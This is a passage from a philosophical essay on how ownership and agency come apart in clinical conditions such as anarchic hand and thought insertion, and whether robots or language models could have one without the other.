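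Asking a model whether it meant to write a word, or whether the text came from "me" or "not me", is a question about agency, because it concerns who produced the text. Doctors can also ask a patient with an anarchic hand about ownership. But in none of these experiments was a model asked both whether a piece of text belonged to it and whether it had produced the text, so they can't show whether a model's answers about ownership and agency would differ.

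## What the cases share and which parts come apart

Researchers have asked people about both ownership and agency, though rarely in the same study or in the same words. The table compares their findings in six conditions. "Insight" here means knowing that the strange experience is a symptom. The row for disowned limbs includes the most extreme form, *somatoparaphrenia*, in which the patient insists that the limb belongs to somebody else.

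| Condition | Perspectival ownership | Mineness | Feeling of agency | Judgement of agency | Insight | How far the loss extends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchic hand | Kept | Kept in interviews; disputed | Lost | "I didn't do that" | Kept | Some movements of one hand |
| Disowned limb | Kept for any remaining sensation | Lost | Unknown | Rarely recorded | Varies | Usually one limb |
| Utilization behaviour | Kept | Apparently kept | Disputed | Accepts the action | Poor | Actions with objects within reach |
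| Delusion of control | Kept | Usually kept for the limb | Lost | "Someone else did that" | Lost | Some movements |
| Thought insertion | Kept, though perhaps disturbed | Disputed | Lost on most accounts | Denies producing the thought | Lost or partial | Usually some thoughts |
| Depersonalization | Kept; disputed in "complete" cases | Weak or absent; disputed | Weak | "I did that" | Kept | Almost everything, often including the surroundings |

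### The disputed entries

People with any of these conditions keep perspectival ownership, with the possible exception of those with complete depersonalization. Metzinger thinks experience in that state no longer belongs to anyone, though patients' reports give this little support. But interviews could hardly have found a loss of perspectival ownership, because people can't describe a pain or a thought that never appeared to them. The column therefore doesn't show that perspectival ownership is impossible to lose.

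The entries also depend on how the terms are defined. In *The Feeling of Personal Ownership of One's Mental States*, Klein uses Albahari's term "perspectival ownership" for the knowledge, which people infer, that their mental states appear differently to them than to anyone else. A confused patient could lose this knowledge and still be in pain.

Philosophers argue most about mineness in thought insertion. The comparison with obsessional thoughts suggests that mineness is lost, but Gallagher would say it is kept, because his notion of ownership is less demanding. In depersonalization, it is unclear whether patients lack a quality that experience normally has or have an extra feeling of foreignness. The doubt about anarchic hand comes mainly from LX's low ownership ratings.

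It isn't clear whether the sense of agency is intact in utilization behaviour. The man who ate the apple accepted that he was eating it, but that is a judgement rather than a feeling. If he also felt that he was doing it, people can feel agency without representing any decision. If he didn't, people can lack the feeling without noticing. To find out, an examiner would have to ask him what eating the apple felt like, as well as why he was eating it.

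The most important gap in the table is agency over disowned limbs, which is marked unknown. These limbs are often paralysed, so there is no movement to feel agency over, and none of the patients the table is based on has clearly reported agency without ownership.

### Why one dissociation isn't enough

*The modular mind and psychiatry* argues that when the sense of self breaks down, patients become aware of the separate modules that make up the mind. This assumes that if illness can separate two things, they were separate parts to begin with.

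Mineness and the feeling of agency might instead draw on the same resource in the brain, with agency needing more of it. Slight damage would then remove agency alone, and severe damage would remove both. An anarchic hand would be the mild case, and the stroke patients who had uncontrolled movements and also disowned the hand would be the severe one. The same problem arose with the stroke patient who understood speech but could hardly speak.

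A double dissociation can rule out this explanation, but only if researchers make the right comparison. For example, a single system might perform two tasks, where performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Anna, who has mild damage, might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, while Ben, who has severe damage, might score 10 and 30. Each does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation. But Anna outscores Ben on both tasks, and different amounts of damage to the one system explain all four scores.

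Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes a solution from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, which is to compare the patients with each other. Anna would have to do better than Ben on one task and worse on the other. Damage to one resource that helps with both tasks can't produce that pattern. Here, people with an anarchic hand would have to feel more ownership of the limb than people with a disowned limb do, and less agency over it. There is good evidence for the difference in ownership, but showing the difference in agency requires the missing entry in the table.

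Experiments on volunteers come closer. Kadlec and van Rooij discuss a stronger pattern called a *reversed association*, in which two measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. They hold that this is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. The experiment with the wooden hand happens to show it:

| Change between conditions | Change in ownership | Change in agency |
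|---|---|---|
| From a reversed hand moved by the experimenter to a normal hand moved by the participant | +3.03 | +4.02 |
| From a reversed hand moved by the participant to a normal hand moved by the experimenter | +2.19 | −2.81 |

So the two ratings can't both depend on a single quantity that only ever raises or only ever lowers each one. But these are group averages for a wooden hand, and the two processes could simply be noticing who moved the finger and seeing which way the hand was facing, rather than two feelings.

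Even a perfect double dissociation would not show how separate the underlying systems are. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. People digest both foods in nearly the same way, so the two allergies would not show that each food has its own digestive system. Similarly, *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between verbal and spatial memory tasks with a computer model that has no separate verbal and spatial modules.

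Chater also points out that people may have a back-up method for one task but not the other. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the same hand and legs, so the dissociation comes entirely from the back-up methods.

Patients with an anarchic hand can see that the hand is attached to their arm, but looking at it won't tell them whether they meant to move it. They might therefore go on calling the hand theirs after the feeling of ownership has weakened, as LX may have done. This difference in what patients can check by looking could partly explain the clearest dissociation between ownership and agency in the table.

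Dissociations can also mislead people about ordinary action. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected many cases in which people act without feeling that they willed the action, or feel that they willed something they didn't do, and argued that conscious will is an illusion. Metzinger (2004), in *Inferences are just folk psychology*, replies that this doesn't follow. The processes behind the feeling of will could still normally help to control action, even if the feeling and the action sometimes occur separately. Similarly, agency might normally strengthen ownership even though ownership can survive without it.

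### Different patients, different evidence

All of this assumes that an answer such as "it isn't mine" measures the same thing in every row. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, explain why that assumption is risky even in a simple vision experiment. Suppose researchers flash a square or a diamond and then hide it with another shape. One participant may answer "square" because they saw it, while another may give the same answer without seeing it, because they have learned that squares cause a flicker in one spot.

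They also describe an experiment in which 24 trained observers reported several aspects of what they saw. As the delay before the second shape increased, observers became less likely to see the hidden shape expand but, when the two shapes differed, more likely to see it rotate. A researcher would therefore have concluded that "awareness" fell if they measured it by expansion, but that it rose if they measured it by rotation.

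Patients draw on varied evidence when they report a loss of ownership or agency, and a single short sentence can combine feeling, comparison and explanation. A stroke patient with a numb arm may look at the arm to judge whose it is. A person with depersonalization may be comparing the arm with how it felt last year, and is likely to add "as if". A person with schizophrenia may leave out the "as if", and may have decided who is responsible before any doctor asks.

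Another weakness of the table is that each row treats patients with the same diagnosis as alike. Davies quotes the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza's warning that averaging patients is justified only if they all have the same damage in every way that matters to the theory, which a shared diagnosis doesn't guarantee. For example, "Some movements, mineness kept, insight lost" describes a typical patient with a delusion of control, but it may not fit every patient with that diagnosis.

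Strokes are also hard to compare with schizophrenia because schizophrenia often develops over years. Neuropsychologists usually assume that brain damage takes something away from a normal system and adds nothing new, which is reasonable for a woman whose hand was normal until her stroke. *"Schizophrenia, Consciousness, and the Self" Twenty Years Later* (Raballo, Henriksen and colleagues, 2025) describes *self-disorders*, unusual experiences of oneself that can precede psychosis and also occur in people with a high family risk of it. A person who has had such experiences since adolescence may never have had a normal system for the illness to take something away from.

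### Components, degrees or an order

Many theories treat ownership and agency as components. *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia* describes a well-known four-component model by the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke: ownership of the body, awareness of its location, a first-person perspective, and agency. Components can still affect one another. Klein borrows a definition from the memory researcher Endel Tulving, under which one system is functionally independent of another if it can operate without the other, though perhaps less efficiently. Ownership of a hand would be independent of agency in this sense even if moving the hand made it feel more one's own.

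Agency and mineness don't seem to be degrees of one thing. If agency were just a large amount of mineness, a toothache should feel less one's own than a deliberate movement, and it doesn't. In depersonalization, mineness can also fade from a pain, where there was never any agency to lose. The reports that Henriksen and colleagues collected do seem to suggest a single scale, since patients' thoughts first feel distant, then not of their making, and finally not theirs. But the same sequence would occur if separate parts failed one after another.

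The third possibility is that one depends on the other, and here a single dissociation is more useful. According to the leading theory of memory in the 1960s, new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Davies describes a patient, KF, whose case contradicted this theory. After a head injury, KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. It didn't matter which task was harder, because the theory ruled out his combination of abilities.

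People with an anarchic hand usually still feel that the hand is theirs, even though they can't control what it does. This is a problem for the claim that people own a limb only because they have agency over it. Obsessional thoughts raise the same problem for the claim about thoughts, since people recognize these thoughts as their own but can't control them. A defender could answer that the hand feels familiar because its owner controlled it for decades before a stroke. This may be true, but then ownership depends on past rather than present agency.

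The opposite claim, that people can feel agency only over what already feels theirs, has no equally good counterexample. Billon explains depersonalization in this way. He thinks patients stop feeling that they act because their intentions no longer feel like their own. The volunteers who controlled a reversed wooden hand come closest to being an exception, but their intentions and their hidden hand presumably still felt like theirs. The evidence therefore counts against the view that ownership depends on present agency. It fits about equally well with the view that the two are partly independent and the view that agency depends on ownership.

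### The self, the arrow and the goal

*The Problem of Mental Action* (Metzinger, 2017) argues that every representation of agency needs all three parts of the juice example: S, O and the arrow between them. An S can occur without an arrow, as in someone who is just tired, but an arrow has to start from an S. On this theory, people should be able to have ownership without agency, but anyone who lost the whole self-model should lose agency too.

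When a patient disowns a limb, S has failed because the limb is no longer part of the patient's model of their own body. Depersonalization affects much more of S, including feelings and memories. If people with thought insertion lose ownership of their inserted thoughts, those thoughts are also missing from S.

With an anarchic hand, the relation is missing: no arrow runs from the patient to what the hand is doing. In a delusion of control, there seems to be an arrow, but it starts from someone other than the patient. The patient who blamed a grandfather, for example, represented him as directed at moving the foot. Explaining this takes a model of another agent as well as S, O and the arrow between them. Philosophers who think that people with thought insertion lose only agency would class thought insertion with delusions of control.

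Utilization behaviour may involve a missing O. The patient sees the apple but perhaps never represents having eaten it as a goal, so the arrow has nothing to point to. Metzinger distinguishes *actions*, in which a conscious goal plays a central part, from *behaviours*, which are purposeful and automatic and typically come with ownership but no agency. Eating an apple because it is there looks like a behaviour in this sense. Healthy people also spend much of the day in behaviours such as mind-wandering, one of Metzinger's examples. The patient is unusual because nothing stops him from eating an apple that belongs to the examiner.

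Some failures fit none of the three. Loss of insight is a matter of belief, since a person with depersonalization and a person with a delusion could have similar damage to S but draw different conclusions from it. Derealization changes how the street outside seems, and the street is not part of S. Neither S nor the arrow explains why a patient would attribute thoughts to Chris in particular.

Thought insertion can go under S or under the relation, depending on which reading one already prefers, so placing the cases in the model is a weak test of it. A patient who could still move a disowned limb would be a better test. The limb would be outside S, but an arrow could run from S to the goal of picking up a cup. The model would then allow the patient to feel agency over the limb, and the patient might say that they were using the arm as one uses a pair of tongs.

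### Is anything missing at all?

The psychologists Jasper Feyaerts, Barnaby Nelson and Louis Sass reject the assumption that people with schizophrenia lack some part of normal self-experience. They criticize the influential view that schizophrenia disturbs the *minimal self*, the basic sense that experiences are one's own. Spencer, Broome and Stanghellini (2024) summarize two of their objections in *The future of phenomenological psychopathology*. First, if the minimal self is a universal feature of consciousness, it is hard to see how it can also be what is distinctively disturbed in schizophrenia. Second, although many patients report a loss of self, some have an exaggerated sense that everything is "for me".

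Feyaerts, Nelson and Sass propose that self-disorders are disturbances of transparency, but they use the term differently from Metzinger. For Metzinger, people feel like someone because their self-model is transparent. On the view that Feyaerts and colleagues explore, ordinary experience is transparent because it presents only the world. Someone watching a kettle is aware of the kettle, not of a self or of their own seeing. If so, there is normally no feeling of self to lose. The disturbance occurs when a person's own experience gets in the way and they notice it.

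Sass calls this *hyperreflexivity*, an exaggerated awareness of things that normally stay in the background. *Self-Disorder in Schizophrenia* (Sass and Feyaerts, 2023) suggests that it may underlie symptoms that seem to contradict each other. *Schizofrenie, filosofie, en het ongrijpbare zelf* (Feyaerts, 2025) applies the idea to thought insertion. When people try to catch themselves thinking, the thought becomes an object in front of them and so seems separate from them. The same effort can make them feel that they are the centre of everything. Feyaerts reports that some patients feel all-powerful and mechanically controlled at the same moment, so writing "lost" under mineness would record only part of their experience.

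Feyaerts also takes a more general argument from Wittgenstein. A person who says "I think it's going to rain" has looked at the clouds, and hasn't checked for a feeling that the thought is theirs. He concludes that ordinary thinking doesn't depend on feelings of agency or mineness, so their absence can't explain thought insertion.

The argument shows that people don't need to consult such a feeling before speaking for themselves, but something may still change when a thought seems foreign. People don't check their sense of balance before they stand up, yet they notice when they are dizzy. Hoerl's patient noticed that the alien thoughts felt different from her own. Her remark doesn't settle whether those thoughts lacked something or had something extra, and the second possibility would fit Feyaerts's account well.

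The proposal's main advantage is that it explains both too much self and too little, which are hard to explain by a missing part. But it is meant only for schizophrenia, and it wouldn't explain the case of the woman who woke to find her hand choking her. Depersonalization is a more serious problem for it. Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer (2020) also attribute that condition to altered transparency, and suggest that patients have trouble switching between living through their bodies and observing them. Many of these patients watch themselves constantly, yet they know that their thoughts are their own. Hyperreflexivity must therefore combine with something else before it leads anyone to say that a thought is somebody else's.

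Feyaerts's disagreement with Metzinger may also be smaller than it looks. In Metzinger's terms, a thought that becomes an object under close attention has moved from S to O. Feyaerts could accept this as a description of thought insertion and still deny that S contributes any feeling to ordinary experience.

It is also uncertain whether self-scrutiny comes before the feeling that one's thoughts are foreign. Scrutiny might cause the feeling, but people whose thoughts have begun to feel foreign also have good reason to scrutinize them. Researchers could ask people at high risk of psychosis several times a day how closely they were watching their own minds and how much their thoughts felt like theirs. If Feyaerts and his colleagues are right, self-scrutiny should usually increase first.

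## Could an artificial system have some of the parts without the others?

People with an anarchic hand lose agency over the hand but usually still experience it as their own. Engineers can try to create the same separation by building a machine that has only one part of a self from the start.

Whether an artificial system could have some of the parts without the others depends on what counts as a part. A part may be a function, such as keeping track of which events the machine caused, or an experience, such as the feeling of having caused them. Existing robots and language models show fairly clearly that some of the functions can exist separately. There is no accepted test for whether a machine experiences anything, so for experiences we can only work out what each theory of the self would allow.

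### Robots that learn their own bodies

The four-legged robot that Metzinger uses as an example dates from 2006. It had eight motorised joints, and its software had to work out how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded its sensor readings, and the software generated 15 candidate models of the robot's body that could explain them. The software then searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most, had the robot carry it out, and used the result to improve the models. Once the models had converged, the software used the best one to work out a way of walking.

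Later robots need less information to model their own bodies. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a damaged robot keeps walking with its old gait while an algorithm uses data from a motion sensor to work out which parts of its legs are missing. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a legged robot that learned how its body moves from a single first-person camera, without any information about its shape. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blurred or noisy images made visual self-models perform much worse, but cleaning up the images restored nearly all of their performance.

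Work on such systems usually assumes that the robot's body has already been identified in the picture. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. They filmed a humanoid robot beside a person and, in simulation, beside an identical robot. The system received the robot's joint angles and unlabelled outlines of both bodies. The researchers trained it to match each set of joint angles with the picture from the same moment. Only the robot's body reliably changes with its joint angles, so the system had to learn to pick that body out.

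It chose correctly 99.7 per cent of the time beside a person and 99.5 per cent of the time beside the identical robot. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same information and scored between 43 and 63 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a body model, which predicts the space the robot fills for any set of joint angles. Using this model, the robot reached a night-light on a table in 44 of 50 attempts. The model takes only joint angles as input, so it should place the arm correctly whether the robot's motors raised it or a person lifted it. It therefore represents the arm as part of the body without recording what moved it, which is roughly ownership without agency in functional terms.

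### A world-model with no self-model

A fixed camera with software that predicts traffic has a model of the world but doesn't need a model of itself. A machine that moves is more likely to have both. Metzinger cites a proof that anything that regulates a complex system must become a model of that system. A robot that controls its own body therefore probably has at least a rudimentary self-model, whether or not its designers intended one.

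Metzinger accepts that a system without a self-model could have experiences. He sets three conditions for the simplest kind of consciousness, none of which requires a self: the contents must be available to many of the system's abilities at once, they must appear as happening now, and they must be transparent. He suspects that nothing has ever been in a state this simple, but he thinks some people have had experiences without a self.

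Zahavi could accept the same machine but say that any experience it had of traffic would have for-me-ness, because the experience would be given to that machine and to nothing else. Metzinger partly agrees, since he grants that selfless states are subjective in the weak sense of belonging to one system's internal model. But by for-me-ness Zahavi means something present in the experience itself, so they disagree about more than terminology.

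Billon would probably agree with Zahavi. Billon thinks that fully conscious thoughts feel like one's own and that no other psychological feature explains this, so he has no reason to require a self-model. Gallagher's position is less clear. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) report that he once discussed a robot with a predictive model, built by Jun Tani, as a possible case of a minimal self, the most basic form of being a subject. Because that robot could act and a traffic camera can't, Gallagher might allow the camera a sense of undergoing experiences, if it had any, but no sense of agency.

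### A self-model that the system treats as a model

The 2006 robot seems to fit this description, since its software kept several models of the body and tested them against each other. But Metzinger applies "transparent" and "opaque" only to conscious representations, and he doesn't think the robot was conscious. He explains transparency by a lack of access to earlier processing, so the nearest functional equivalent of opacity is having that access.

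Language models can acquire some access of this kind, as did the models Geiping trained to report on their own specialised subnetworks. One has 256 subnetworks per layer, so guessing which ranked highest for a word would rarely succeed, and the text doesn't contain the answer. The models learned to answer without losing other abilities. But correct answers about single words don't amount to a self-model, just as a person can notice a twitch in one muscle without picturing their whole body. To have this profile, a system would need to represent itself as a whole and have access to how it produced that representation.

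Metzinger predicts that a machine with complete insight into its own representations, if it were conscious, would have no experience of being a self. The closest human case is a lucid dream, in which people realise that the world around them is a dream but still seem real to themselves. He therefore suggests that every conscious experience may need some minimum of transparency. If so, such a machine would not be conscious at all, and his prediction could never come true.

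The other three philosophers should expect the sense of self to survive. Zahavi thinks that for-me-ness belongs to every experience, whatever the system knows about its own workings. Gallagher's minimal self doesn't require the ability to reflect on oneself, so reflecting more accurately shouldn't abolish it. Billon would count transparency as another psychological feature that mineness doesn't depend on. This profile would therefore be the best of the four for testing Metzinger's view against theirs, if anyone could tell what the machine experienced.

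### Tracking authorship with no body to own

Language models have no body, but those that call a prefilled word an accident are keeping track of authorship, at least when asked. *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018) describes an earlier simulated agent that did something similar by correctly attributing its own actions to itself.

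In *Minimal Self in Humanoid Robot "Alter3" Driven by Large Language Model* (2024), Yoshida, Baba and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a robot that couldn't sense the position of its limbs. They put the robot in front of a mirror and told GPT-4 to find out whether it controlled the robot. GPT-4 sent movement commands and received written descriptions of what the robot's camera showed afterwards. It answered correctly in eight of the ten trials in which the robot carried out the commands, and in eight of the ten in which the robot moved at random instead.

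But when the researchers didn't mention the mirror, GPT-4 identified the reflection as another robot imitating its movements. It had linked its commands to their effects without identifying the body that carried them out. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' body model represents the robot's body but not who moved it. These are two different machines, so together they show only that engineers can build each function without the other.

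Yoshida and colleagues also showed GPT-4 pictures of a knife touching a hand, seen from the robot's position. GPT-4 usually described the hand as artificial and rarely suggested that it might be its own. But when the hand was in a natural position, GPT-4 chose to pull it back in all five trials. The researchers conclude that the system had ownership only at the level of feeling and agency only at the level of judgement.

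The claim about ownership is hard to accept. GPT-4 was told that it could move the visible arm and was instructed to include emotional expressions. A model trained on human writing can describe how a frightened person reacts to a knife without feeling that the hand is its own.

All four philosophers could allow a feeling of agency in a system without a body, but none of them could easily allow it in a system with no ownership of any kind:

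- Metzinger requires a conscious self-model, from which the arrow to the goal can start. In people, constant signals from the body's interior anchor this model, so a system without a body would need some other anchor.
- For Gallagher, a feeling of agency is itself an experience that someone undergoes, so it already brings ownership in his sense.
- Zahavi would say that a feeling of agency, like any experience, comes with for-me-ness.
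- Billon makes agency depend on intentions that have mineness, which a system could have without limbs.

### Fluent "I" statements with no self-model behind them

Nobody would take a few lines of code that print "I am tired" as evidence of a self. Language models are a less obvious case because some of their statements about themselves are accurate. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgments about their own limits with their behavior. The researchers ask a model whether it needs outside help with a task, without letting it attempt the task, and separately observe whether it uses a tool. All the models did much worse on tasks that called for their own internal abilities. They evidently have only patchy information about themselves.

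The poor scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini in the robot experiment don't show that they lack a self-model, because the body they had to find wasn't theirs. Most tests of embodiment in such models don't help either, because they provide little evidence about whether the models represent any state of their own. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) finds that these tests have concentrated on how models interact with their surroundings.

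If a system had no self-model, Metzinger would say that its "I" statements expressed no experience of being someone. Gallagher and Zahavi would reach a similar conclusion because they take the basic sense of self to be more primitive than language, so a system could tell a coherent story about itself and still lack that sense.

Billon treats depersonalization as a loss of mineness, but some patients with the condition still say "I", at least to say that they feel unreal. So on his view, fluent use of "I" is poor evidence of mineness, even in people.

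### Losing a part and never having had the whole

The main objection to drawing lessons for machines from patients is that most patients once had an ordinary sense of self. An anarchic hand, for example, shows that ownership can remain after agency is lost, but not that ownership could have developed without agency.

Chen and colleagues showed how this can happen in a robot. They deliberately mislabelled some of the outlines used to train its body model, so the model sometimes learned from the other body. The table shows how well the model's predictions then matched the robot. The score is the space that the predicted and actual bodies share, divided by the total space they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

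| Outlines labelled correctly | Match with the robot's body |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.107 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 100% | 0.902 |

With half the labels wrong, the system could not usefully distinguish itself from the other body, and it learned almost nothing about its own shape. Once trained, though, the body model no longer uses the component that picks out the robot, and it would still work if engineers deleted that component. The robot needed the component to learn the body model, but someone who examined only the finished robot might conclude that the two had always been independent.

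But in the same experiment, labels supplied by the researchers worked just as well as labels from the robot's own system. The body model needed correct information about which body was the robot's, wherever it came from. This suggests that a designer can give a machine what a child has to learn, so machines don't have to acquire their abilities in the human order.

Animals provide a second reply to the objection. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) notes that even relatively simple organisms have neural circuits that distinguish the effects of their own actions from outside events. These organisms never had a human sense of self to lose. The objection therefore fails when applied to functions, because both evolution and engineering have produced some of them without the others.

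It is much stronger for experiences. The most relevant human evidence comes from people who feel limbs they never had. Metzinger describes AZ, a 44-year-old woman born without forearms or legs, who had felt phantom forearms, fingers, legs and feet for as long as she could remember. They were less vivid than the rest of her body, but she experienced them as part of it. More than a fifth of children born without an arm or a leg later develop a phantom. Feeling that a limb is one's own therefore doesn't require having moved it.

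But AZ had the rest of a human self. Her brain may have contained an inborn map of the body, or she may have built one by watching other people. Her case shows that someone can experience a body part they never physically had, but not that a system without the rest of a self could have that experience.

A more radical objection is that no present machine could have any of these experiences. Prescott and colleagues describe the view that subjectivity depends on being a living thing, which constantly maintains itself and resists decay. Robots don't breathe or digest, and they sense little of what happens inside them. Even on Metzinger's theory, a robot could have an excellent self-model without experiencing anything.

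Researchers could use machines to compare losing a component with never having had it. Prescott and colleagues describe a robot whose controller had one layer for intentions and another for sensing and movement. When its designers slightly disturbed the connection between the layers, error signals appeared inside the network. A greater disturbance made the robot's actions disorganised or repetitive. To make the comparison, researchers could remove a component from one trained robot, train a second robot without it, and see whether the two behaved alike. Any difference would show how having once had the component affected the first robot's behaviour.

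### Evidence that doesn't depend on what a system says

A robot that learns to limp after losing part of a leg may not have a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that robots can recover by searching for movements that work, without first modelling their bodies. A better test is a task that the robot hasn't practised and that knowing one good way to limp wouldn't help with. Chen and colleagues' robot used its body model to pass an arm through a hole in a board and reach a light behind it in 10 of 14 attempts.

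Tests of authorship have to rule out simple learning from reward. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) describes a simulated baby with one limb connected to a mobile. Like real infants, it moved that limb more when doing so moved the mobile. When the experimenters disconnected the mobile, real infants moved even more, as if trying to make it move again, but the simulated baby stopped. It had learned which movement brought a reward without representing that the movement caused anything.

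Passing a mirror test is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) explains how to make a robot respond to a mark on its face by teaching it what its face normally looks like, and treats mirror recognition as a relatively low-level form of self-knowledge. In *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), a robot correctly rejected another robot that made the same movements at different times, but it would mistake a perfectly synchronised one for itself. Researchers could test whether a system has a model of its body by showing it a synchronised robot of a different shape. A system that tracks only authorship of movements should accept the other body as its own, while one that also has a body model should reject it.

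Tests for the remaining profiles must examine the system's internals. Geiping requires a genuine report about an internal state to change when the state changes, even if the visible text stays the same. If engineers could find and remove a language model's self-model, they could check whether its "I" statements changed. Unchanged statements would show that the self-model had not been producing them. A system that treats its self-model as a model should also behave differently when it has reason to distrust that model, for example by checking where its arm is before reaching past a glass.

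None of these tests detects experience, and neither do some measures from human experiments when applied to robots. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (2018) reports that a robot's estimate of its hand's position drifted towards a rubber hand much as people's estimates do. Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, reproduced the illusion in six experiments, using a humanoid robot and simulations. A system that combines conflicting signals about where its hand is will show this drift whether or not it feels anything. In people, the drift counts as a sign of felt ownership only because they also say that the rubber hand feels like theirs.
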